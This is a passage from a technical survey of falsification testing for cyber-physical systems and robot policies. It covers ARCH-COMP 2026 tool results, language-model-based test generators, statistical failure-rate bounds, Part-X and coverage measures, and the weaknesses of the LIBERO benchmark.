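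| SC: condenser pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | No result | 0 | 0 | No result | 0 | No result |

Random testing can miss a failure in AT1 that any driver could guess. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives two inputs from the free version that show how narrow the failing region is. With full throttle and no braking throughout, the car reaches 120.2 within the 20 seconds. If the throttle starts to ease off after about 17 seconds, the car reaches only 119.6. Random testing draws each throttle and brake setting separately, so it rarely gets them all right at once. If four throttle settings had to be in the top tenth of their range and four brake settings in the bottom tenth, only one random draw in 100 million would qualify.

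The score gives useful guidance on AT1, since more throttle brings the car closer to the limit. CRLFal falsified AT1 in every trial, after 31 simulations on average. But ARIsTEO and ATheNA never falsified it, so useful guidance from the score doesn't guarantee success.

An input that breaks CC4 is harder to guess. The tools control only the throttle and brake of the first car, and each of the other four reacts to the traffic automatically. CC4 requires that, at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with the last two cars at least 8 apart begins within the next 30 seconds. To break it, the search has to use a car three places ahead of the pair to prevent any such stretch from starting for 30 seconds, so one close approach isn't enough. CRLFal and ForeSee each did this in eight trials, while ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian method, ConBO-LS, did it in one.

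No tool broke SC, the steam condenser requirement, in 2026, although tools had broken it in earlier years. In 2021 Breach broke it in 48 of 50 trials by searching over the timing of regular pulses in the input signals. In 2025 FReaK broke it in all ten trials of the free version, after 45 simulations on average. The 2026 result therefore reflects the limits of the tools that tried, including the kinds of input they considered.

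Guided search was most valuable on a minority of requirements. At least one tool falsified each of the four requirements that random testing failed to falsify in eight or more trials. But the right tool varied by requirement, and a tester facing a new system would not know in advance which to use.

### Why the competition has no winner

Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others. They advise engineers to choose the tool that suits their needs. The results also have many gaps, since some tools can't handle certain requirements and some teams didn't have time to set them up. CRLFal, for example, has no results for the fuel controller or the pacemaker.

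The tools also had different simulation limits. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations. ConBO-LS had 1,500 for each system rather than for each requirement, so all ten transmission requirements shared the same 1,500. Its five successes in ten trials on AT1 are therefore hard to compare with ForeSee's eight.

The reported averages can also mislead, because they leave out the trials that failed. For example, requirement CCx is that each pair of neighbouring cars must keep a gap of more than 7.5. ATheNA broke it after 47 simulations on average and random testing after 397, which makes ATheNA look about eight times as fast. But ATheNA succeeded in only three trials and random testing in six. If every failed trial used all 1,500 simulations, ATheNA needed about 3,550 simulations per counterexample and random testing about 1,400.

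Ten trials are also too few to distinguish tools with similar success rates. A tool that succeeds 80% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten. The organizers used 50 trials until 2022, when they cut the number to allow more simulations in each trial (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*).

The 2026 competition also lacked FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025. FReaK fits a linear approximation to the system's behaviour and calculates which input should bring the system closest to a violation. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison of the 2025 results, FReaK had the best result on 20 of 21 requirements in the free version. It found a violation of AT1 after about five simulations. Guided search can therefore be far more efficient than the 2026 results suggest, at least for systems that a linear model approximates well, which probably excludes robots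 that react to camera images.

### The human work behind the results

The choice of which inputs a search may try can affect its results more than the choice of optimizer. The gear requirement AT51, for example, requires a car that shifts into first gear to stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. Two versions of the test differed only in the permitted shape of the inputs. Random testing found a violation in one of ten trials in the free version, after 923 simulations, and in all ten trials in the constrained version, after about 20 simulations on average.

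A tool's choice of inputs can also make a requirement easy to break with little optimization. FalCAuN allows only three throttle settings (none, half and full) and two brake settings (none and full) for the transmission. It reportedly broke AT1 in all ten trials of the free version, while random testing over the full ranges never did. In 2021, Breach began its searches with up to 64 tests at the extremes of the input ranges. Ernst and colleagues pointed out that when Breach consistently succeeds in fewer than 100 simulations, extreme inputs or a quick random sample are probably enough to break the requirement.

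In the free version of the competition, teams must choose "reasonable" inputs and justify their choice without outside knowledge of the solution. In practice, the organizers use common sense to judge this. In the 2022 edition, the developers of the tool FalStar let the inputs change at only two to four points. They knew beforehand that this was enough to break every transmission requirement, and they kept the same setting for most of the other systems.

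Some teams also tune their tools for each problem. FlexiFal's developers chose the number of initial simulations by trial and error, making it as small as they could while still finding a failure. The reported counts appear to leave out the simulations used for this tuning. Menghi (2023) notes in *ARCH-COMP 2023* that tuning is often difficult, especially for teams new to the competition.

ATheNA relies on human knowledge most openly, through scores that its developers wrote by hand. For AT1, the handwritten score rewards a high throttle and a low brake, which nearly describes an input that violates the requirement. For AT51, the developers gave the automatic STL score no weight and relied only on their own score, which rewards throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50%, in that order, together with heavy braking.

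Even with this help, ATheNA needed 86 simulations on average to break AT51, about four times as many as random testing needed. In 2026 it never broke AT1, though in 2023 it broke the constrained version in all ten trials, probably because its settings had changed. A good hint is therefore of limited use if the optimizer chooses its simulations badly.

### Language models as search tools

Language models can supply some of the same knowledge without an engineer having to study each system. GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 to propose tests, broke AT1 and AT2 on its first simulation in all ten trials. It broke the pacemaker requirement in every trial after about five simulations. Random testing needed 576 and succeeded only six times. GLLMPro also succeeded ten times on a version of the levitating-magnet requirement that is harder to break because it allows a larger error, while no other tool succeeded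 more than five times.

GLLMPro did worse on other problems. It needed more than three times as many simulations as random testing to break AT54, a requirement about gears. On CC5, a complicated rule about the gaps between cars, it succeeded in seven of ten trials, while random testing succeeded in all ten. It has no results for ten of the 29 requirements, including CC4, SC and all five artificial systems.

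Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues developed a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, and tested it with GPT-5 mini on 21 requirements in the free version. The tool prompts the model for one input at a time. Each prompt includes the requirement, the signal names, the ten most recent tests, some of the system's outputs and the moment in each run that determined the score. With a limit of 100 simulations per trial, LLM-Falsifier matched or beat every 2025 tool on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six of them, it succeeded with its first simulation in every trial.

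They say that a purely numerical optimizer essentially cannot succeed on its first simulation, because it has no information yet. But in the 2026 competition ForeSee, which uses CMA-ES, found violations of two fuel-control requirements on its first simulation in all ten trials. An optimizer can do this if its starting point happens to be in the failing region. They also list zero successes for random testing on six requirements. Menghi reports that nobody had run random testing on four of these, including the F-16's, so those four zeros are probably missing results.

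LLM-Falsifier never broke the gear requirements AT51 and AT54, whose scores stay flat over large areas. It also failed on SC and on the magnet requirement with the larger permitted error, and it broke the ordinary magnet requirement in only one of ten trials. Knowing what a throttle does is little help in predicting how a neural network will respond to a particular sequence of inputs.

The successes could have come from reasoning about the signals or from memorized answers. The transmission problem has been public since 2015, and researchers have published many results on it. A model trained on some of these results might recognize the requirement and reproduce the known answer, that full throttle breaks it.

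Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues provide some evidence on this from an experiment in which they removed information from the prompt and ran the search with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. When the model saw only numbered inputs and their scores, it found an input that violated AT1 in nine of ten trials, after an average of 25.2 simulations. When they added the signal names and the requirement, it succeeded in all ten trials, after an average of 1.4 simulations. For CC1, a requirement on the gap between cars, the average fell from 11.4 simulations to 1.0.

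The result shows that the words matter, but not whether the model was reasoning or recalling, because the names and the formula would help with both. In another part of the experiment, with the names and the requirement in the prompt, the model broke AT6b in nine trials, after 50.7 simulations on average. When the prompt also showed the system's outputs over time, the model succeeded in all ten trials, after an average of 14.2 simulations. Memory of a published answer would not explain this improvement, so the model was probably using the feedback.

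Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also read the reasoning of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it solved AT1. The reasoning included the line "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." This inference is simple and requires no memory of the benchmark, but a model can also generate a plausible explanation for a memorized answer. A better test would use a new system, or the same transmission with the throttle and brake names swapped. A model relying on the swapped names would start with the wrong input and have to correct itself. Neither team reports such a test.

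The extra context can also make results worse. GPT-5 nano broke CC5 in all ten trials when it saw only numbers, but in only five when it also had the names and the requirement. Larger models did better on some of the hard problems. GPT-5 mini, with more reasoning, broke CCx in all ten trials, while GPT-5 nano broke it in one. Both tools used models more than a year old, so current models may do better.

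Calls to a language model also take time. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per step on the transmission problems, which is hard to justify when a simulation takes a second. The delay matters much less when each rollout takes several minutes, so language models may suit robot testing better than they suit the competition's own systems. Kitchen scenes also contain objects with meaningful names, such as knives and hot pans, and a language model can suggest dangerous arrangements of them before the first rollout. It is less clear whether it can predict which arrangements will make a particular policy fail, since that also depends on the policy's training.

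### Learned controllers for robot arms

Most of the competition's systems have conventional controllers. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on systems with AI controllers. Each algorithm failed to find a requirement violation in at least one system where another method could find one.

*Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, by Zhou, Song and colleagues (2023), is the closest of these early studies to robot manipulation. They built eight manipulation tasks in Isaac Sim, a physics simulator, and trained neural-network controllers for them by reinforcement learning. Their falsifier varied the starting arrangement of each task, ran the controller and scored the run against an STL requirement for completing the task, so the counterexamples were task failures.

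The experiments compared random search with two optimizers. Nelder-Mead keeps a small group of test points and repeatedly replaces the worst one with a point nearer the better ones. Dual annealing combines simulated annealing with local searches. Each method had 30 trials per controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial.

Dual annealing gave the best results overall. On two tasks, random search had one more success than dual annealing with one of the controllers, but dual annealing did noticeably better on the other tasks. Nelder-Mead did poorly, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it got stuck in local minima. Breach reduces this risk by using a version of Nelder-Mead that starts from the most promising of about 100 earlier tests.

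The search also found failures in controllers that had earned high rewards in training. A controller can earn reward for progress, such as moving towards an object, without reliably finishing the task. Like the competition's organizers, who studied different systems, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the best search method depends on the task. However, the controllers they tested each learned a single task and did not have to interpret written instructions.

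### What carries over to vision-language-action models

The competition's tools search over a modest number of values, from three starting angles for the F-16 to 40 throttle and brake settings for the line of cars. A test of a VLA can involve just as few if the tester varies only the lighting and the positions of a few objects. But the outcome can change more abruptly with these settings. Moving a cup slightly can change which object the policy reaches for, whereas more throttle makes a car faster in a fairly regular way. Most of the competition's optimizers would also have to be modified to search over discrete choices, such as the wording of an instruction.

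The competition's requirements also differ from those for a VLA. People wrote them as formulas in advance, and for the transmission and the fuel controller they set the limits so that violations would be possible but fairly hard to find. In 2022 the organizers dropped a wind turbine benchmark because nearly every tool broke it easily. The share of requirements that random testing breaks therefore reflects how the organizers chose the problems, and it can't be used to predict how often random scenes will expose a failure in a VLA. A VLA also needs a new requirement for each new instruction, so ATheNA's approach of writing each score by hand would quickly become impractical.

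When the competition's checker reruns a submitted input, it should get the same result, apart from small numerical differences. With a VLA whose movements depend on random noise, it would have to repeat each test several times. The number of simulations would also be a problem, because at three minutes per rollout, one trial of 1,500 simulations would take 75 hours, and the ten mandatory trials for each requirement would take 750 hours.

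Robot testing still needs a random baseline, since several elaborate tools did worse than random testing on easy requirements. It also needs to include failed searches and tuning runs when measuring the effort taken to find a counterexample. CRLFal's step-by-step rewards might also be useful for robots, because a simulator can measure the distance between a gripper and a hand throughout a rollout. The search could then move the simulated hand in response to the robot's actions, although the tester would have to restrict it to movements a real person might make.

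## What a search covers, and what it shows when it finds nothing

A tester who had only the 2026 competition results could have concluded that the steam condenser was safe, because no tool found a violation of its requirement that year. To interpret a search that finds nothing, the tester has to separate three questions: whether the system can fail, how often it will fail in use, and how much of the search space the tests covered.

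Falsification can directly show only that a system can fail, which takes a single counterexample. Finding no counterexample does not show that the system is safe. The share of guided runs that fail is also not a failure rate, because the optimizer steers the runs toward failures. If 40 of 200 guided runs fail, for example, half of the 200 may have taken place in one corner of the counter where the robot rarely operates in normal use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats estimating the probability of failure, which matters for acceptance and certification, as a separate task.

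### What clean random runs establish

Random runs without a failure do put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a policy fails on a randomly drawn scene with probability p. It passes one run with probability 1 − p and n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the tester can bound the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

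The 95% refers to the procedure. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, a tester would see 300 clean runs at most 5% of the time. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%. Corso and colleagues also give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, but it takes about 18,400 clean runs to reach 1% with that bound.

A 1% bound is weak for a robot that works around people. At that rate, a household robot that does 20 tasks a day would fail dangerously about once every five days. To bound the rate at one in 100,000, the tester needs 300,000 clean runs, which would take 15,000 hours of simulation at three minutes each.

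The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester drew scenes from. In a uniform draw, every hand position on a kitchen counter is equally likely, but people often reach for the microwave handle. Suppose the robot fails when, and only when, a hand is in a small area around the handle that makes up 0.5% of the search space. Then 300 uniform draws have a 22% chance of missing that area. If hands are there during 10% of real tasks, the robot fails in 10% of them, which is ten times the tester's bound.

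*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for a regulator who can watch a policy run but can't inspect its code. The regulator writes safety rules in STL, collects rollouts and scores each one against each rule. For each rule, the regulator then looks at the total score, the worst score and the average score of the violating runs. If the worst score is far below that average, the regulator asks the designer to study rare but severe failures.

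Sakano and colleagues tried this on a policy that played the racing game *Mario Kart*, using 100 rollouts on one track. The track and goal were the same each time, so the runs differed only because of randomness in the policy. If all 100 had obeyed a rule, the regulator could have bounded the violation rate at 3% for that track, but not for any other. Sakano and colleagues say they don't address coverage or rare events. Across six rules for the game and a mobile robot, retraining guided by the scores raised the rate at which runs obeyed the rules by 43.8% on average, but the worst violation became milder for only three of the six.

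### Why the bound fails for guided runs

The derivation of 3/n multiplies the same probability, 1 − p, by itself n times, which is valid only if every run is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. An optimizer violates this condition because it uses earlier scores to select where to test next.

Suppose 5% of kitchen scenes lead to a collision, all of them with a hand to the right of the microwave. The chance that 300 random draws all miss those scenes is about one in five million. But a CMA-ES search might start on the left, find slightly lower scores there and narrow its distribution around a harmless local minimum. It would then almost never test the right side, so all 300 runs could pass, and the 3/n rule would give a bound of 1% when the true rate is 5%.

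A guided search that finds no failures can also be stronger evidence of safety than the same number of random runs that find none. CRLFal, for example, quickly found a violation of the speed requirement AT1, which random testing never did. But to quantify this evidence, the tester has to know how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. That depends on how the score varies across the search space, which the tester doesn't know. Running the same search on a policy with a known fault would give a rough estimate of that likelihood.

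Software testers have studied the same problem in fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without learning from earlier ones, whereas a greybox fuzzer uses feedback about which parts of the code each input reached. Many of the statistical methods in the framework *STADS* (2018) assume that the chance of generating a given kind of input doesn't change much during testing, which isn't true of greybox fuzzing.

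Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators made for blackbox fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk that a greybox fuzzer would find an error if it ran a little longer. A greybox fuzzer gets better at reaching a given error as it learns, so a long early period without errors is less reassuring than it looks. An engineer who trusted these estimators might stop the fuzzer orders of magnitude too early. The risk here is that the fuzzer's next input reveals an error, not that an error occurs in everyday use, but relying on these estimators is the same mistake as applying 3/n to an optimizer's runs.

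The simplest remedy is to reserve some of the simulation runs for fresh random draws. The 3/n rule holds for those runs whatever the optimizer did with the others. If the developer later changes the policy, the tester needs a new set of draws, because the changes may have fixed only the failures in the old set.

### Recovering a rate with importance sampling

A tester who knows how often each kind of scene occurs in use can test dangerous scenes more often and correct for it afterwards. This method, called importance sampling, weights each failing run by the scene's probability in use divided by its probability of being drawn in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

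For example, suppose a hand is near the microwave door in 1% of real tasks, but the tester samples such scenes half the time. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 have a hand near the door and 50 of those fail, while the other 500 all pass. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimated failure rate in real use is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. Sampling scenes as often as they occur in real use would have produced only about one failure in 1,000 runs, too few for a useful estimate.

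The method works only if the tester has some chance of drawing every scene that could fail in use. It also becomes unreliable when a few runs have large weights. In the example, scenes without a hand near the door have a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. A single failure among them would add about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, tripling it. Corso and colleagues describe ways to limit the effect of large weights, such as capping them or combining the result with an estimate from ordinary random runs.

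The ideal distribution would draw only failing scenes, in proportion to how often they occur in use. The tester can't construct it without already knowing which scenes fail, so practical methods approximate it from the failures found so far. An optimizer can supply these failures, but not every optimizer's runs can be reweighted. CMA-ES draws scenes from a known bell-shaped distribution, so each scene has a probability density to divide by. Most forms of Bayesian optimization pick the scene that looks best instead of drawing one at random, so they provide no such density.

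If no run fails, the estimated failure rate is zero and the tester again needs an upper bound. The 3/n rule limits the failure rate among the scenes as the tester drew them, and multiplying that limit by the largest weight gives a limit for everyday use. In the example, 1,000 runs without a failure would give a limit of 1.98 × 3/1,000, or about 0.6%, while 1,000 ordinary draws would give 0.3%. Importance sampling therefore helps to measure a rate when there are failures to count, but it can't lower the overall limit when there are none.

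*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate model to estimate the failure rate. The search finds failures while it builds the estimate, and the tester can then pick out the most likely one. Methods like this need a realistic distribution of use. For a household robot, a developer would have to know how people arrange their kitchens, where they stand and what they ask for, and few developers will have that data before release.

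### How Part-X estimates the failing share

Part-X, one of the algorithms in the tool Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates what share of the search space fails without needing a distribution of use. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, developed it because ordinary falsifiers give no guarantee when they run out of simulations. It works as follows:

1. Part-X treats the whole search space as one box. It runs some tests spread across the box and fits a Gaussian process to their scores.
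2. It uses the model to choose further tests that are likely to score lower than any so far.
3. It evaluates the model at thousands of points, which requires no simulation, to estimate the lowest and highest plausible scores in the box.
4. If even the highest plausible score is negative, it labels the box as violating the requirement. If even the lowest is positive, it labels the box as satisfying it. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along a randomly chosen setting and repeats the process on both halves.
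5. It keeps running a few tests in the labelled boxes, mainly where the model predicts a higher chance of failure, and it withdraws a label that new results contradict.
6. When it has labelled every box, can't divide the remaining ones further or has used up its budget, it adds up the share of the space where the models predict a negative score.

Part-X fits a separate model to each box, so it can handle a score that jumps from one part of the space to another. Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much of the space Part-X mislabels, but the proofs assume that the score is smooth within each of a set of regions, that the models' main parameters are known in advance, and that the system behaves the same way each time. A policy that starts its movements from random noise violates the last assumption.

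Part-X did well on the F-16 fighter with its three starting angles. When the aircraft started at 2,300 feet, 50 searches of up to 5,000 simulations each gave an average estimate of 0.0687% for the failing share. The same total number of random runs gave 0.0679%, with a much wider confidence interval. At 2,350 feet, neither method found a crash. For 250,000 random runs without a crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.0012% on the failing share. Part-X's upper bound was about 250 times lower because it uses the scores, and the lowest score it found was still 12 feet above the ground. That lower bound is justified only if Part-X's models are right about the scenes between the tests.

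The results from the 2026 competition are much less reassuring. Khandait and colleagues report bounds from Part-X, with up to 2,000 simulations per search, but decline to analyse them in depth. The table shows some of the requirements from the constrained version. As a rough check, the last column divides the number of violations that random testing found by the number of runs it used, assuming that unsuccessful trials used all 1,500 runs.

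| Requirement | Part-X's successful trials | Average simulations | Part-X's 95% bounds on the failing share | Share suggested by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT52: car stays in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 10 of 10 | 67 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| CCx: neighbouring cars keep a gap of more than 7.5 | 10 of 10 | 607 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| CC4: last two cars regularly keep a gap of at least 8 | 0 of 10 | – | 0 to 0 | Below 0.02% |
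| AT1: car stays below a speed of 120 | 10 of 10 | 31 | 0 to 0.06% | Below 0.02% |
| PM: pacemaker keeps its pace count within limits | 8 of 10 | 254 | 0 to 0.34% | 0.06% |
| AT6b: low engine speed implies low road speed | 10 of 10 | 308 | 3.4% to 20% | 0.2% |
| CC1: last two cars stay within 40 of each other | 10 of 10 | 18 | 28% to 89% | 6% |

For AT52 and CCx, Part-X found a counterexample in every trial but estimated that none of the space fails. Both zeros are most likely estimation errors. Rounding doesn't explain them, because Khandait and colleagues print the bounds in scientific notation, which could show a share as small as one in a trillion. Random testing also broke AT52 in all ten trials, after about 74 runs on average, which would be practically impossible if the failing region were that small. The failing region for CCx is small, but random testing still found it in six of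 ten trials.

This conclusion assumes that Part-X and random testing drew from the same set of inputs, which is not certain. For AFC27, a fuel-control requirement, Part-X estimated that 59% to 73% of inputs violate the requirement, while random testing found no violation in ten trials. The two results can't both be right for the same set of inputs.

The number of settings is a likely cause of the errors. CCx has 40, and Pedrielli and colleagues left problems that have many settings to future work. Part-X needed at least 20 tests in each box, so 2,000 simulations allowed about 100 boxes at most. Cutting each of the 40 settings once would produce about a trillion boxes. The models therefore had to cover large areas with few tests, and for AT52 they also had to fit a gear score that stays flat and then jumps. A smooth model can represent an isolated counterexample as a narrow dip that covers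 almost none of the box.

The confidence bounds don't reveal this problem. In the F-16 study, Pedrielli and colleagues calculated them from the variation between repeated searches. If the competition results use the same method, ten searches with the same error will give a narrow interval around a wrong value. Errors also occur in the other direction. For AT6b, the lower bound is about 16 times the share suggested by random testing.

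Part-X is good at finding failures, and it broke requirement AT1 in every trial. For CC4, however, it found no failures and estimated their share at zero, although CRLFal and ForeSee each broke that requirement in eight trials. A tester could use Part-X to search, but should check a reported share of zero against separate random runs.

### Measures of coverage

Some measures describe how thoroughly a set of tests has explored the search space without estimating a failure rate. Corso and colleagues discuss two that depend on the spacing of the tests. One is dispersion, the greatest distance from any point in the space to its nearest test. Suppose the tester varies only the position of a hand along a one-metre counter. Ten evenly spaced tests, the first and last 5 cm from the ends, have a dispersion of 5 cm. If all ten are on the left half of the counter, the dispersion is at least 50 cm.

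Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference, across all regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If all ten tests are in the left half, that half has 100% of the tests and 50% of the space, so the discrepancy is at least 0.5. Subtracting the discrepancy from 1 gives a coverage score.

Both measures become less useful as the number of settings grows. With ten values for each of six settings, a full grid has a million points. The measures also weight every setting equally, so a tester can raise the coverage score by trying many wall colours that don't affect the robot.

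For discrete settings, testers can count combinations instead. A suite has t-way coverage if every combination of values for any t settings appears in at least one test. Ten settings with four values each have more than a million full combinations but only 720 pairs of values. Each test contains 45 pairs, so two-way coverage needs at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen. Two-way coverage is efficient if most failures depend on one or two settings, but it can miss a failure that needs a knife, a dim lamp and a hand on the left at the same time.

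Trajectory coverage measures what the robot did in the tests, for example which positions its gripper passed through. It can reveal that 300 different scenes all led to nearly the same movement. Corso and colleagues point out that some states may be unreachable, such as a gripper position behind the refrigerator, so the score may never approach 100%. One solution is to track how much coverage each new test adds and stop when the gains become very small.

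Fuzzing researchers use a related method, the Good-Turing estimator, to estimate the chance of seeing something new. It divides the number of program parts that exactly one test has reached by the number of tests. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that this can fail when one unusual test reaches many new parts at once. In their example, 1,021 parts have been reached only once after 100 tests, which gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the tests that reached at least one such part. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, their estimator's median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's.

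Someone testing a robot could apply the method to kinds of behaviour, defined for example by which objects the gripper touched and in what order. The chance of a new kind of failure is at most the chance of a new kind of behaviour, as long as the categories are fine enough to separate failures from normal runs. The method was designed for random draws from a fixed distribution, so it has the same problem with optimizers as the 3/n rule. However, Lee and Böhme's version also reduced the error for greybox fuzzers.

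A search with higher coverage doesn't necessarily find more failures. Part-X concentrates its tests near the boundary between passing and failing, so it covers the space less evenly than random testing. In the F-16 experiments with a starting altitude of 2,338 feet, Part-X found a crash in 35 of 50 searches, while random testing with the same budget found a crash in 15. Coverage is more useful for showing which regions a search hasn't tested, since it can't find failures there. It is still unknown whether any of these measures predicts the number of failures found in a VLA.

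*Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) uses a different criterion for what is left to explore. It fits a surrogate model to the STL scores and runs the next test where the model is most uncertain or has made large errors. The aim is to describe accurately how the controller performs across the whole space, so even large areas need few tests if their results are predictable.

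### What every search misses

No search can find failures outside its search space. If the tester varies only the plate, the hand and the lamp, no test will include a child sitting on the floor. Elimelech and colleagues observe that most falsification tools need a fixed number of settings, which doesn't suit a room where objects come and go. Their method instead changes the whole environment a little at a time. But a larger space takes more work to search, and someone still has to decide what it may contain. Developers can use incident reports to expand it, and they can have the robot stop or ask for help when it encounters conditions outside the tested range.

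Software testers face a similar limit. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach, and that no general method can decide which code is reachable.

A search also misses any harm that the requirement leaves out. If the requirement is only that the bread gets warm, nothing steers the optimizer toward runs with a fork in the microwave. The best available remedy is a set of rules that apply to every task, such as limits on force, speed near people and contact with hot or sharp objects. People should also watch a random sample of the runs that passed, since they may notice a danger that nobody had written down. The tester can then write a new rule and, if the simulator saved enough data, rescore the old runs without simulating them again.

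A search can miss failures inside its search space when the score is flat or misleading, because the score doesn't guide the optimizer towards them. A handwritten second score like ATheNA's can help, but random draws are more dependable because they don't use a score. If 750 of 1,500 runs are random, they will almost certainly hit a region that makes up 1% of the space, but they have only about a 53% chance of hitting one that makes up 0.1%. Both the optimizer and the random draws may therefore miss very rare failures where the score is flat.

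Faults in the simulator can produce failures that would never happen on a real robot, or hide ones that would. Developers can identify the false alarms by repeating counterexamples on hardware, but they have no counterexample to repeat when the simulator hides a failure. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) suggests searching over the simulator's physical parameters. In one example, a controller keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart when the cart receives the expected push of 10 newtons, but the pole falls when the push is 20 newtons.

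One method looks for the smallest change in the simulator's parameters that leads to a violation, because small errors in a simulator are more likely than large ones. An outer search proposes a change, and an inner search looks for a failure under it. For a kitchen robot, the parameters might include the friction of a cup, its weight and the delay of the camera. If a 5% change in friction makes the robot drop the cup on someone's hand, finding no failure at the original setting is weak evidence that the robot is safe. The method can't test effects that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator doesn't model liquids, for example, the search can't find a case where hot tea spills from the cup.

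## What curated test suites measure in robot policies

Researchers still compare VLAs mainly by their success rates on curated benchmarks, as Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues note in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026). A falsifier can't easily replace benchmarks for this purpose, because it tests each policy on different scenes. If it finds 40 failures in one policy and 25 in another, the second policy may be better, or the search may have worked less well on the second policy.

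A fixed suite starts every policy from the same scenes, so a developer can rerun it after each update and see exactly which scenes the policy now fails. The success rate is also easier to interpret than the share of guided runs that fail. Designers can choose the tasks that households need, whereas a uniform draw from a large search space may consist mostly of scenes that nobody will ever encounter. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) severely criticises the field's most widely used benchmark, but still credits standard suites with making comparisons fair and reproducible.

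### How LIBERO works

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed the LIBERO benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They took sentence templates from Ego4D, a large dataset of everyday human activities, and filled them with objects available in a simulator. This produced 130 tasks, such as opening a cabinet drawer and putting a bowl inside.

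A file for each task lists the objects, their starting positions and the goal. The goal is a set of true-or-false conditions, such as the bowl being in the drawer, and the simulation ends as soon as all of them are true. Liu and colleagues also provide 50 demonstrations per task, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm.

Tests of VLAs usually cover 40 of the tasks, in four groups of ten. The Spatial group has two bowls that differ only in position, the Object group has a different item to pick up in each task, the Goal group has ten goals in one scene, and the Long group has tasks with more steps. Developers typically fine-tune a model on demonstrations of these tasks, then run it from 50 fixed starting states per task, or 2,000 rollouts in total.

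The goal conditions don't cover side effects, so if the arm knocks a glass off the table on its way to the drawer, the rollout still counts as a success.

### Why a score near 100% says little

Many policies now succeed on nearly every LIBERO run. *Learning Skills from Historical Action Trajectories* (2026) reports 1,976 successes in 2,000 rollouts, or 98.8%. Chance can shift such a score by about half a percentage point in either direction, so LIBERO scores no longer reliably rank the leading models.

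The test scenes are also almost the same as the training scenes. Ide and colleagues measured the starting positions in the Object group. In six of its ten tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 starting states, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. Each of these positions is within 5 mm of one used in the demonstrations.

A program can therefore do well by replaying demonstrations. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built one without training a policy. It stores about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations. During a test, it finds the 13 stored moments that most resemble the current one in camera image, arm position, instruction and timing. It then blends the movements that followed them, giving more weight to the closest matches. The program succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO rollouts, a higher success rate than three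 of the nine VLAs they tested (π0, SmolVLA and, by about one point, π0-FAST). A score in the low nineties is therefore no evidence that a policy can do more than replay demonstrations, though the result doesn't prove that the VLAs work this way.

Ide and colleagues tested this more directly by moving the target object 4 to 12 cm and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. To exclude positions that might have been too hard for any policy, they kept only those where a separate model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. Two other models, π0.5 and X-VLA, both score about 98% on the standard Object tasks. At the new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of runs and X-VLA in 22.1%. In one task, X-VLA went from succeeding in every run to failing in every run when the object was moved 8 cm.

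Further training can make a policy worse at the shifted positions without affecting its standard benchmark score. After Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on one task, it still succeeded in all the standard runs, but its success rate at the shifted positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

The score also depends on settings outside the model. A VLA predicts a series of movements and carries out some of them before it processes new camera images. With its default setting of 50 movements between image updates, π0.5 scored 85.7% on the standard Object tasks and 40.2% at the shifted positions. With 10 movements, it scored 98.2% and 89.5%. For a fair comparison, testers therefore need to report these settings as well as give every model the same scenes.

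### What happens when testers change the scenes

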